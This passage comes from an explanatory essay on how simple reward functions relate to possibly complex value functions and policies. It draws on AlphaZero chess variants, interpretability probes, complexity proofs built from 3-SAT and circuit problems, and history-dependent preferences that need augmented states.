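The values for classical chess are close to those in chess books, which suggests that the method works reasonably well. Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating any of the numbers as definitive, and the smallest differences may be noise.

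Part of the change comes from measuring values in pawns, since every other piece looks weaker if pawns become stronger. But this can't explain all of it, because the other pieces also change relative to one another. A queen is worth 1.7 rooks in classical chess and about 2 rooks in the last two versions in the table.

AlphaZero's play reflects these shifts. With sideways pawns, it often exchanges a knight or bishop for two pawns, which would usually be a bad trade in classical chess. When pawns can move only one square at a time, Black can move a knight to a5 in a position where this would be a mistake in classical chess, because White could advance a pawn two squares to b4 and attack two knights at once. The programs all had the same goal, winning the game, although an observer who compared their play might think their goals differed.

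One of the nine versions does change the reward, by making stalemate a win instead of a draw. This lowered the estimated value of a rook from 5.63 to 4.76, but it affected the openings less than any of the rule changes that gave players extra moves. Tomašev and colleagues found that the classical program's opening lines were about 13 times less likely for the program that played with stalemate as a win, and about 30 billion times less likely for the one that played with sideways pawns (differences of 2.6 and 24.2 in natural logarithms). Stalemates are rare and come late, so this was a mild change to the reward, whereas a reward for losing would have changed play throughout the game.

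### What researchers found inside chess networks

AlphaZero computes values with a neural network rather than storing them in a table. The network takes a position and outputs an estimate of the result, between −1 and 1, and a probability for each move. A search then uses both to look ahead. The estimate approximates the average result of AlphaZero's games against itself, not the exact value against a perfect opponent.

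McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in this network. They took many of the concepts, such as king safety and mobility, from Stockfish 8's evaluation function and wrote 116 more themselves. Each of the network's 20 main layers outputs 16,384 numbers, called activations. For each concept and each layer, they trained a probe, a simple formula for predicting the concept from a weighted sum of a small share of the layer's activations.

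Many of the probes worked. From the tenth layer on, a probe could account for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Others detected whether the opponent was threatening mate, so the network must look ahead to some extent even without the search.

McGrath and colleagues also used human concepts to predict the network's estimate of the result, and repeated this at many points in training. When they used only piece counts, they got weights close to the usual piece values after about 128,000 of the million training steps. With broader concepts, they found that material began to matter after about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after about 32,000, although the reward stayed the same throughout training.

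Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games from different stages of training before he saw any of these results. He thought that the program evaluated material only crudely at 16,000 steps, and that it improved mainly in king safety between 32,000 and 64,000 steps. His assessment makes it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of the probes.

The probes didn't find some concepts that people have named, many of them about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. These concepts may still be in the network, because a probe that can use only a few activations has trouble with information spread over many squares. Even a successful probe for king safety shows only that the information is available in a layer, not that the network uses it to estimate the result.

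Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people had not named. They point out that the final goal of a plan is the same in every position, but the intermediate goals, such as capturing a certain piece or controlling more of the board, depend on the context. To find these intermediate goals, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction in the activations that separated them. They kept a candidate only if another network could learn it from examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first condition alone removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

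Four top grandmasters then studied example positions for the remaining concepts, and all four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. In one example, most players would capture a kingside pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The grandmasters could learn such ideas from examples, even though no standard chess term describes them.

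More recent work has tried to break down whole networks. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the part of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, that picks moves. They replaced the computation in each of the network's 15 layers with an approximation made of 32,768 features, for a total of almost half a million. Only a few of a layer's features are active on any square.

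Lin and colleagues list, as examples, 21 features that they could name and check against a rule. One marks the opponent's knights and is never wrong. Another is active when the network's estimated result is above 0.8, indicating a likely win. About 90 per cent of its activations are in such positions, but it misses more than half of those positions. Features for tactical threats are less reliable, and Lin and colleagues could not interpret some features.

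We can't always tell from a feature's name what it does in a given position. In one position, White could mate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 29 per cent. When Lin and colleagues switched off a feature that marks White's pawn on g2, the probability rose to 91 per cent. The g2 pawn had nothing to do with the mate, but they think the feature made the network give too much weight to defence.

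Other parts of networks look like small preferences. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions a component in a 5-million-parameter chess model that suppresses aimless knight moves. Nobody rewards or penalises such moves, but the suppression could easily be described as a dislike of them.

A network's moves can also conflict with its own values. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined a version of Leela that outputs both moves and an estimate of the result. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the network finally chose another. Most of the winning moves were part of a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, its own estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move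 it chose. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed its activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. Someone who watched only the moves would conclude that the network valued safety more than its estimates of the result imply.

The estimates can also be poor in unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) discusses a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level (a rating of 2750) without any search. Its play falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960, which has the same reward and almost the same rules but shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns.

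### Finding the aim behind the values

Suppose an observer had AlphaZero's estimates for millions of positions but didn't know the rules of chess. The observer would find that the estimates tend to rise with extra queens and rooks, a bishop on an open diagonal and a well-protected king. A chess network contains so many features that the list could run to thousands of apparent preferences, most of them with exceptions.

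In a table of exact values, a checkmate has the value 1, but so does a won position forty moves earlier. So an observer couldn't find the goal by looking for the position with the highest value.

The observer doesn't need the list, because the rules determine which positions are one move apart and which ones end the game. The observer can use them to run the same kind of checks as on the values in Wentworth's number game. If the state includes the counts that the draw rules depend on, every game ends, so only the values of finished games remain to be explained, and the one-line reward gives all of them. A trained network's values would pass these checks only approximately, so the observer would also have to decide which discrepancies are errors and which are signs of some other goal.

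An apparent preference for keeping the queen shows that the list could be misleading. In one version of chess that Tomašev and colleagues tested, players may capture their own pieces. AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning. Its training did not discount later rewards, so it had no incentive to win quickly. As long as the win was safe, giving up the queen did not reduce its expected reward.

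## Logic puzzles: proofs that values can be harder to represent than rewards

Tables of the exact values of chess endgames fill terabytes, but nobody has proved that a small circuit couldn't compute those values. Complexity theory is of little help with chess, because it is the study of how the computation a problem needs grows with the problem's size, and a chessboard always has 64 squares. Researchers have therefore built decision problems out of logic puzzles, which can be any size. For some of these problems, they have proved that small circuits can compute the reward and the transitions but not the values. Several of the proofs assume an unproven conjecture that most experts believe.

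### The 3-SAT puzzle

Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cleo may or may not come to dinner, and that the host has three requirements:

1. Ann comes.
2. Ann stays away or Bob comes.
3. Ann stays away, or Bob stays away, or Cleo comes.

Only one guest list works. Ann has to come because of requirement 1, then Bob because of requirement 2, and then Cleo because of requirement 3. If the host crosses out "or Cleo comes", requirement 3 means Ann and Bob can't both come, so no guest list works.

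Computer scientists call this kind of puzzle 3-SAT. It has variables, which can be true or false, and clauses, each of which joins exactly three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. With $a$ for "Ann comes" and so on, the host's requirements are

$$(a \lor a \lor a) \land (\neg a \lor b \lor b) \land (\neg a \lor \neg b \lor c),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". (Repeated literals fill up the shorter clauses.) An assignment gives each variable a truth value, and it satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. The question is whether any assignment does.

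Checking a given assignment takes little time, even for a formula with thousands of clauses. Finding one that satisfies the formula may take much longer, because $n$ variables have $2^n$ assignments. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which someone can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every other problem in NP. Most experts believe no such method exists. Existing programs solve many large formulas quickly, but all of them are slow on some.

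### Rewards for solving the puzzle

Feng and Zhong turn this puzzle into a decision problem. Each $n$ has its own problem, which covers all formulas with $n$ variables and $n$ clauses. Any other formula can be brought into this form by adding unused variables, or clauses that are always true, such as "Ann comes or Ann stays away". A state consists of the formula ψ, the current assignment $v$, and a counter $k$. At the start, every variable is false and $k$ is 0.

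The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and their effect depends on the counter:

1. At $k = 0$, action 1 means trying to solve the puzzle, and the counter moves to 1. Action 0 means giving up, and the counter jumps to $n+2$.
2. While $k$ is between 1 and $n$, the action becomes the truth value of variable number $k$, and the counter goes up by one.
3. When $k$ is greater than $n$, the counter goes up by one whatever the agent does.

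The agent acts $n+2$ times, without discounting, and the reward is

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v \text{ satisfies } \psi \text{ and } k = n+1,\\ 0.5 & \text{if } k = 2n+2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that tries to solve the puzzle reaches $k = n+1$ at its last action, and one that gives up reaches $k = 2n+2$. Solving the puzzle therefore earns 1, giving up earns 0.5, and trying without success earns 0.

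For the dinner party, $n$ is 3 and the agent acts five times. Backward induction starts from the eight complete guest lists and gives these values:

| What the agent has decided so far | Original requirements | Without "or Cleo comes" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| To try | 1 | 0 |
| To try; Ann stays away | 0 | 0 |
| To try; Ann comes | 1 | 0 |
| To try; Ann comes, Bob stays away | 0 | 0 |
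| To try; Ann and Bob come | 1 | 0 |
| To try; all three come | 1 | 0 |

The value of a starting state is 1 if some assignment satisfies the formula and 0.5 if none does, so knowing this value is enough to tell whether the puzzle has a solution. An estimate with an error below 0.25 is also enough. The best first action gives the same information, because the agent should try the puzzle exactly when a solution exists.

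The formula is part of the state, so a single value function has to encode the answer to this question for every formula of a given size. For $n = 3$ there are about 10 million formulas and 726 million states.

Feng and Zhong prove that the reward and the transitions lie in the circuit class AC0. This class contains the functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with constant depth and polynomial size. The circuit for the reward looks up the truth value of every literal, checks all the clauses in parallel, and compares the counter with two numbers. The number of layers doesn't depend on $n$.

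The optimal policy and the optimal values, however, are NP-complete to compute. Feng and Zhong state this for the action values at the first step, and their proof also covers $V^*$. An action value, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts optimally. Strictly speaking, "NP-complete" applies to yes-or-no questions, so the theorem is about whether a value exceeds a given threshold. Someone who can answer that question can also find the value to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the range in which it can lie (*On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, 2025).

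The result carries over to neural networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision. Such networks can compute the reward and the transitions of the 3-SAT problem. They can't compute its optimal policy or values unless NP equals TC0, the class of problems solvable by AC0 circuits with added majority-vote gates. Hardly anyone believes the two are equal. Feng and Zhong also give a general recipe for turning any NP-complete problem into a decision problem with the same properties.

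### Working out the answers in advance

An answer can be hard to find and still be short. For example, finding a way to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match may take a long time, but the finished colouring takes up little space. Perhaps a thousand years of computation could likewise produce a small circuit that outputs the best action for every state.

Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, examined this possibility with an earlier decision problem based on 3-SAT. The environment draws literals at random until they make up a formula, and the agent has to declare whether the formula has a solution. The environment then assigns each variable a random truth value. If the agent declared that the formula has no solution, it gets a reward of 2. If it declared that the formula has one, it gets $2^{n+1}$ when the assignment satisfies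 the formula and 1 otherwise.

With three variables and one satisfying assignment out of eight, declaring a solution is worth 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 16 = 2.875 on average, which is more than 2. If the formula has no solution, the same declaration is worth only 1. So to choose the best action every time, the agent has to determine correctly whether each formula has a solution. The rules and the reward are the same for all formulas with $n$ variables, so someone could study them for any length of time before the formula is drawn. Liberatore proves that even then, no data structure of polynomial size lets the agent find the best action in polynomial time, unless polynomial-size circuits can solve every problem in NP, which most experts consider very unlikely.

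The same reasoning applies to Feng and Zhong's problem. A polynomial-size circuit of any depth that computed its values would solve 3-SAT for all formulas of a given size.

Allender, Arora and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* for worlds like those of Koller and Parr, in which each fact depends directly on only a few others. In their construction, the agent answers questions from an examiner who flips coins and has limited computing power. The agent gets a reward only if it convinces the examiner, and a single bit of the state records whether it has. For infinitely many problem sizes, no polynomial-size circuit can choose actions whose return is within any fixed polynomial factor of the best possible. The proof assumes that polynomial-size circuits can't solve every problem that a computer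 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which is a weaker assumption than Liberatore's. If it holds, they write, the difficulty of planning is "representational rather than just computational".

### An easy policy with a hard value

In the 3-SAT problem, the policy is as hard to represent as the values. In Feng and Zhong's other construction, the policy is easier to represent than the values. The state contains a circuit with $n$ gates and a list that gives the output of each gate as 0, 1 or "unknown". All the outputs start as unknown. An action picks a gate and, if that gate's inputs are known, fills in its output on the list. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the last gate's output turns out to be 1.

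Suppose gate 1 is always 1, gate 2 is always 0, gate 3 computes "gate 1 and gate 2", and gate 4 computes "not gate 3". The agent can fill in the outputs in order as 1, 0, 0, 1, so the starting state has value 1. In general, an optimal policy is to pick the lowest-numbered unknown gate whose inputs are known. An AC0 circuit can compute this policy, which requires no foresight. The policy is optimal even if the last gate is 0, because then no policy could earn a reward.

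(This policy is optimal if the agent receives its reward only at the end, as in Feng and Zhong's diagram. Their formula gives a reward at every step at which the last gate shows 1. An agent could then earn more by skipping gates that don't affect the result. The values are hard either way.)

Finding the value of the starting state requires working out what the circuit will output. This problem is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Experts believe that such problems must be solved largely one step at a time, so running many processors in parallel would help little. A neural network with a fixed number of layers works mostly in parallel. It can therefore represent the problem's reward, transitions and policy, but it can't represent the values unless TC0 equals P, the class of all polynomial-time problems.

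| | 3-SAT problem | Circuit problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and transitions | AC0 | AC0 |
| Optimal policy | NP-complete | AC0 |
| Optimal values | NP-complete | P-complete |

Feng and Zhong see a possible hierarchy in these results, in which the reward and transitions are easiest to represent, the policy comes next, and the values are hardest. Unless the number of actions is enormous, the policy can't be much harder to represent than the action values, because an agent that has those values only needs to pick the action with the highest one. But the reward and transitions are not always easier to represent than the policy and values. For example, if a world has complicated transitions and no rewards, all its values are zero and every policy is optimal.

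Liberatore's earlier analysis implies, under a separate complexity assumption, that some policies with small circuits have value functions that no small circuit can represent.

### Earlier constructions: shifted digits and counted switches

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a large gap can appear even if the state is a single number between 0 and 1. They measure complexity by the number of straight pieces in a function's graph. Networks with common ReLU units compute functions made of straight pieces, and with a fixed number of layers they need exponentially many units to produce exponentially many pieces.

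The example is easiest to follow with the state written in binary. Both actions double the number and drop the whole part, which shifts all the digits one place to the left. Action 1 also adds $2^{-H}$, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead still matter to the agent. For γ = 0.9, $H$ is 10, so the addition flips the tenth digit and sometimes carries into earlier ones. The reward is 1 if the first digit is 1 and 0 otherwise, minus about 0.08 if the agent takes action 1.

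A 1 in the tenth place will later move to the front and earn a reward, so the agent should put a 1 there whenever it can. The optimal policy is to choose action 1 exactly when the eleventh digit is 0. This digit alternates between 0 and 1 as the state runs from 0 to 1, so the graph of the policy has $2^{11}$ = 2,048 pieces, while the transition for each action has at most three. For γ = 0.99 the policy has about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ pieces. The value function is a fractal, like the gambler's. Any policy that earns even 92 per cent of the optimal return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with $H$.

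To test whether this happens only in specially designed worlds, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random ones with a horizon of ten steps and transitions of at most four pieces. In 8.6 per cent of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator meant to produce more jagged transitions, the optimal policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7 per cent of worlds. In one such world, the policy had 765 pieces and the action values about 40,000. A standard learning algorithm did not come close to the best return there, even with 16,384 hidden units and a million practice runs. The agent did come close when it combined its learned values with planning three steps ahead in a learned transition model.

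Zhu and colleagues object that this theory covers only one very special problem and that the number of straight pieces isn't a general measure of complexity, so they use circuits instead. In their warm-up example, the state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent gets a reward when all the bits are 0. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the value is positive exactly when the number of 1s is even. This is as hard for a constant-depth circuit to compute as whether the lamp with many switches is lit.

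Their main example, the Majority problem, has a row of $n$ switches and a pointer. One action flips the switch at the pointer, and the other moves the pointer to its next position. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step at which the pointer is at its final position and the switches match a target pattern. There are $2n+1$ steps in all. The pointer needs $n$ moves to get to the end, and each of the $d$ wrong switches needs one flip, so the value of a starting state is

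$$V^* = (2n+1) - n - d = n + 1 - d .$$

With three switches, two of them wrong, the agent needs three moves and two flips, which leaves two of the seven steps for collecting rewards. The first binary digit of $d$ shows whether more than half of the switches are wrong, and constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponentially many gates to compute this. The same kind of circuit can compute the reward and the transitions with only polynomially many gates. Unlike the results about 3-SAT, this result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Zhu and colleagues also prove it for almost all versions of the problem in which a randomly chosen rule limits when the agent may flip a switch.

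Most people would still call $n + 1 - d$ a simple function. Feng and Zhong point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers can easily compute a majority vote. The Majority problem therefore shows a gap for one kind of circuit but not for neural networks, so they needed NP-complete or P-complete constructions.

### Simulated robots and language models

Both groups tested their theories on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Zhu and colleagues used five environments, including a four-legged walker and a hopping leg. They trained an agent in each, then fitted small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to the transitions, the reward and the agent's estimate of the optimal action values. Across five runs per environment, the networks' relative errors were consistently much larger for the action values than for the transitions or the reward. The result was the same with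 other network sizes and with values estimated from sampled returns.

Feng and Zhong used four environments and added the policy to the comparison. They tried networks with two or three layers, 16 or 32 units per layer, and 30,000, 100,000 or 300,000 data points, with five runs for each combination. For all twelve combinations in every environment, the error was largest for the values, followed by the policy.

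These experiments support a weaker claim than the theorems. The "optimal" values came from a trained network, so a network of that size can represent them. The results show that much smaller networks fit these values poorly, and some of that misfit may be due to errors in the estimates. The comparison may also favour the transitions, because a robot's position changes little from one moment to the next, so a network that just copies its input would already predict much of the next state.

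Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, tested a related prediction on language models that solve mathematics problems. The state is the problem plus the solution so far, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer. The value is the chance that a particular model, rather than an optimal solver, will finish correctly. If this value is hard to estimate because it must be computed in a fixed number of layers, then making the estimating model larger should help little, but letting it write out intermediate reasoning should help more.

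The experiments used predictors with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, training each size ten times. The predictors that gave a number immediately had nearly the same average error at every size, and their accuracy varied sharply between runs. Predictors that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10 improved more with size and varied less. These results fit the theory, but they don't establish that the written reasoning caused the difference, because the reasoning predictors also learned from examples written by GPT-5.

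### The objection from description length

All these results measure representation complexity, but the values in these examples are all simple by description length. In the Majority problem, the value is $n + 1 - d$. In the 3-SAT problem, the value of a starting state is 1 if some assignment satisfies the formula and 0.5 otherwise. Even the policy with $10^{30}$ pieces only requires looking up one binary digit.

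This holds for every finite problem with a computable reward and transition model. Write $K(X)$ for the description length of $X$, $R$ for the reward function and $P$ for the transition model. A program that outputs the values can consist of four parts: a description of $R$, a description of $P$, the discount factor, and a fixed piece of code for value iteration, which runs until the remaining error is below a chosen limit. Hence, at a fixed precision,

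$$K(V^*) \le K(R) + K(P) + K(\gamma) + c .$$

The constant $c$ is the length of the planning code plus a little punctuation to separate the parts. It is the same for a delivery robot and for a world with a trillion states. For a problem with a fixed number of steps, the code uses backward induction, and the number of steps replaces γ.

So if "complex" means "hard to describe", a simple reward function can produce complex values only if the world itself is complicated. But the computation grows without any such limit. For a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables, the obvious program tries up to $2^{100}$ assignments. At a billion per second this takes about 40 trillion years, yet the program is only two digits longer than the one for three variables. Similarly, Dong and colleagues describe planning as an implicit way to represent the action values. Planning needs only the simple transitions, but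 a planner that tries every sequence of $k$ actions takes $2^k$ times as long.

The bound matters to anyone who wants to infer a goal from values. An observer who prefers short explanations can explain the values briefly, as the result of planning well for this reward in this world.

### Observers with limited computing power

One can reply that a short description is useless to someone who can't run it, and Liberatore's theorem supports this. Even if an observer knows the rules and the reward and has had unlimited time to prepare, they can't always predict what an optimal agent will do if they have only polynomial time and storage once they see the state.

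But an observer doesn't need to predict everything to recognise a goal. Someone who can look up the value of any state in the 3-SAT problem can run the same kind of checks as on a table of chess values, and each check takes only three lookups. Feng and Zhong note that the action values at the last action equal the reward, so the rule "1 for a satisfied formula" can be read directly from them. Both methods take little computation, although computing the values from scratch takes a lot.

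An observer who sees only the values of starting states has a harder task. They have a list of formulas, each labelled 1 or 0.5. If they suspect that 1 means "has a solution", they can test this by choosing an assignment, writing clauses that it satisfies, and checking that the resulting formula has the value 1. Testing the label 0.5 is harder, because nobody knows a way to give, for every formula without a solution, a short proof that it has none.

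An observer watching the agent faces the same asymmetry. If the agent finds a satisfying assignment, anyone can check it, but if the agent gives up, there is nothing to check. It may have given up because the formula has no solution, or because it prefers to give up on all difficult formulas, and for large formulas the observer may have no practical way to tell which. Limited computing power therefore hides some facts about the agent's goals, even though it doesn't hide the reward function in general.

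If no feasible circuit computes V*, any real agent must act on an approximation, and the bound above doesn't apply to that approximation. The shortest description of a trained network's values may have to include much of its training data and its random starting weights. A real agent's values may therefore need a long description, but the extra length comes from the errors and accidents of training, not from the reward.

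### When the values stay simple

The values can be simpler than the world. Feng and Zhong call worlds with complicated transitions and no reward pathological, but milder cases seem common. Dong and colleagues mention states where some variables behave in arbitrarily complicated ways but, like the colours of the parked cars in the delivery robot's world, don't affect the reward.

Values also stay simple if the agent looks only a few steps ahead. With one step left, the action values are the reward function. Each further step adds another round of the Bellman equation. If there are only a few actions and their results are predictable, a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can still compute the values for any fixed number of steps. The hardness proofs need a horizon that grows with the size of the problem.

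Whether the values are simple sometimes depends on the form of the rules. If every clause has two literals instead of three, a polynomial-time method can determine whether a formula has a solution, so the values of the starting states are easy to compute. If the next state is a linear function of the state and the action, and the reward is quadratic with a penalty for large actions, the values are quadratic too. But a good policy can be hard to find even when the values have a simple form. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) considers policies whose action values are weighted sums of known features, and uses 3-SAT to show that the learning problem can still be computationally hard.

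The theorems about 3-SAT also concern the worst case. They imply that no small circuit is right about every state, but one might be wrong about only a few. In Feng and Zhong's problem, the number of clauses equals the number of variables. A large random formula of this kind almost certainly has a solution, because random formulas usually become unsolvable only at a little over four clauses per variable. A circuit that always outputs 1 would therefore be right about nearly all starting states. Most of the hard formulas have many clauses about a few variables, plus unused variables that make the two numbers equal.

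Some hardness results avoid this weakness. Allender and colleagues note that their problem can be set up so that every small circuit does very badly on a substantial share of inputs. It is not known whether anything similar happens in the tasks people give to agents. Dong and colleagues looked for it in several simulated robot tasks, including one in which a hand turns a cube, and in every task a sufficiently large network matched the best known performance.

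## The song and the round trip: preferences about how things happen

The delivery robot, the chess program and the puzzle solver all get their reward for something that happens in a single step, such as the arrival of a parcel. People also care about how things happen over a longer time. Such a preference may fit into one sentence, but even a complete description of the present may not show how well things are going. The states must then include information about the past before anyone can give them values.

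### Goals that a snapshot can't settle

A traveller in Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If she could have stayed put each time and cares only about which city she is in, her choices are inconsistent, because she would have to prefer San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley. But if she enjoys round trips, her choices are consistent.

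Ngo also describes someone who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. (This example comes from Rohin Shah.) His last example is an author who wants to write a timeless book, one that will have at least one reader in each of the next thousand years.

You can't tell from a snapshot of the world whether the musician or the author has succeeded. When the last note sounds, the room, the instrument and even the musician's memories may be the same whether or not the other notes came before it. In the thousandth year, there may be no trace of whether anybody read the book in year 412, and a library register listing a reader for that year may be forged. A snapshot from year 412 isn't enough either, because it doesn't show whether anybody will read the book in later years.

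These snapshots may still contain everything that matters for predicting the future, as Sutton and Barto require of a state. The missing facts matter only for judging whether the goal has been achieved.

One could object that the laws of physics are reversible, so the exact state of every particle today would in principle reveal who opened the book centuries ago. Ngo replies that our expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such low-level features of physics. Ngo also argues that if the present does contain the whole past, then preferences over states are as unrestricted as preferences over histories, and have the same problems.

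*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) lists chess, freestyle swimming and tennis as cases where only the final result counts, whereas judges of gymnastics, figure skating and diving score the whole performance. Ngo thinks that people who live by moral rules or virtues also care about histories, and that almost everyone does this to some extent.

### Adding a record to the state

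The usual repair is an augmented state, which consists of the ordinary state $s$ and a record $m$ of whatever in the past still matters to the agent's preferences. A fixed rule updates the record after every step:

$$m_{t+1} = f(m_t, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Suppose the round trip is worth 200 dollars to the traveller, and she gets this benefit when she arrives back in San Francisco. Her record is the number of legs she has completed. Without discounting, backward induction gives these values:

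| City | Record | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | No legs completed | 50 |
| San Jose | One leg completed | 100 |
| Berkeley | Two legs completed | 150 |
| San Francisco | Three legs completed | 0 |

San Francisco appears twice with different values, so no utility function that depends only on the city can be right. If the function also depends on the record, the values are consistent, and paying for each leg is the best choice.

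For the author, if each step lasts a year, the record needs only one bit, for whether somebody has read the book every year so far. Let the reward be 1 if this is still true after a thousand years and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the best efforts to promote the book give it a 99.9 per cent chance of being read in any year. The value at the start is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. After 900 unbroken years, the value is about 0.90. If nobody read the book in year 412, it is 0, even if the libraries, the readers and the remaining copies are exactly the same as in the unbroken case.

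Other rules need much longer records:

| Rule | What the record must show | Possible records |
|---|---|---|
| Be in Berkeley at the end | Nothing | 1 |
| Have a reader every year | Whether this has been true so far | 2 |
| Play the 500 notes of a song in order | How many notes are done | 501 |
| Never visit any of 20 places twice | Which places the traveller has visited | 2^20 = 1,048,576 |
| Visit all 20 places once, then go back the way you came | The order of the visits | About 2.4 × 10^18 |

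All five rules are one sentence long, but the size of the record each one requires depends on how many differences in the past can still matter. A traveller who must not repeat a place needs to remember which places she has visited, but not their order. If she has to go back the way she came, she needs to remember the whole outward route.

The values can be hard to compute as well as numerous. Suppose the traveller gets a reward of 1 for visiting all 20 places without a repeat, and roads connect only some of them. The value of an augmented state is then 1 if some route leads through all the places she hasn't visited yet, and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which for $n$ places is NP-complete, like 3-SAT. But the values have a short description, because the planning program needs only a few extra lines to update the record.

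A designer who doesn't know which parts of the history matter could record all of it, but 50 moves among 20 places allow up to about 10^65 different histories. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that rewards depending on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning.

### The smallest record that is enough

In the examples above, it was easy to see from the rule what the record had to contain. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the record from the preferences themselves. His model is about someone who chooses how much to consume in each of a fixed number of periods, and whose tastes and attitude to risk may depend on the past, for example because they have grown used to luxury. He treats two histories as the same state if they meet three conditions:

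1. They have led to the same physical state.
2. The person rates every plan for the future equally after either of them.
3. If the same further step follows both, the resulting histories are again equivalent.

The same idea applies to the traveller who must not repeat a place. Going from A to B to C or from B to A to C leaves her in the same place with the same places left to visit, so the two histories merge. Going from A to D to C stays separate from going from A to B to C, because going to B next would break the rule only in the second case. If she cares about nothing else, all histories in which she has already broken the rule and ended in the same place merge.

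The third condition ensures that the record can be updated. Someone who knows the merged state and the next step can work out the next merged state without knowing the earlier steps.

Haskell proves that any other record that allows step-by-step evaluation must make at least all the distinctions that this one makes. He also shows that a version of the Bellman equation holds on the merged states, so backward induction gives a policy as good as any that uses the full history. This requires that the available options depend only on the merged state. For example, a rail pass the traveller bought last week may affect where she can go without affecting what she wants, and the state must then include the pass.

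The theorem also assumes that preferences are consistent over time. If a person will prefer one plan to another whatever happens next, they must already prefer it now. A person violates this assumption if they want to start a diet tomorrow but know that they will want cake instead then.

Haskell's record is the smallest possible, but it can still be large. When a trip must end with a return by the same route, the record must distinguish every possible outward route. His construction also starts from a complete ranking of plans after every history, so it defines the right record but doesn't show how an observer without that ranking could find it.

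### What a reward on single steps can express

Without a record of earlier steps, a reward that depends only on the latest step can't express every task. A task can be stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a certain length. For each of these forms, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no matching reward function.

Their argument is easy to follow with rooms and buttons in place of abstract states and actions. Bob goes back and forth between two rooms, and presses either a red or a blue button each time before he leaves. Alice wants him to use a different colour in each room, and doesn't mind which colour goes with which room. She therefore needs a reward that makes exactly two policies optimal:

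- Red in the left room and blue in the right room.
- Blue in the left room and red in the right room.

If both are optimal, then either button is optimal in either room. So pressing red in both rooms is also optimal, which Alice wanted to rule out. Adding one bit to the state to record the last button Bob pressed solves the problem, because Alice can then penalise him for pressing the same colour twice in a row.

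*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, the shorter version of the paper, gives a similar example in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another example, Bob never enters a certain room. Alice can't use a reward to make him prefer one action in that room to another, because his return is the same either way.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no matching reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed greatly from one another. For any finite world, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. A designer can use this algorithm to check whether the states need more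 information.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from preferences over histories instead of policies. They add increasingly strong conditions to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and prove which form of utility each one allows. In the table, $u$ is the utility of a history, $r$ is a reward for its first step, and $m$ is a positive number that also depends on that step.

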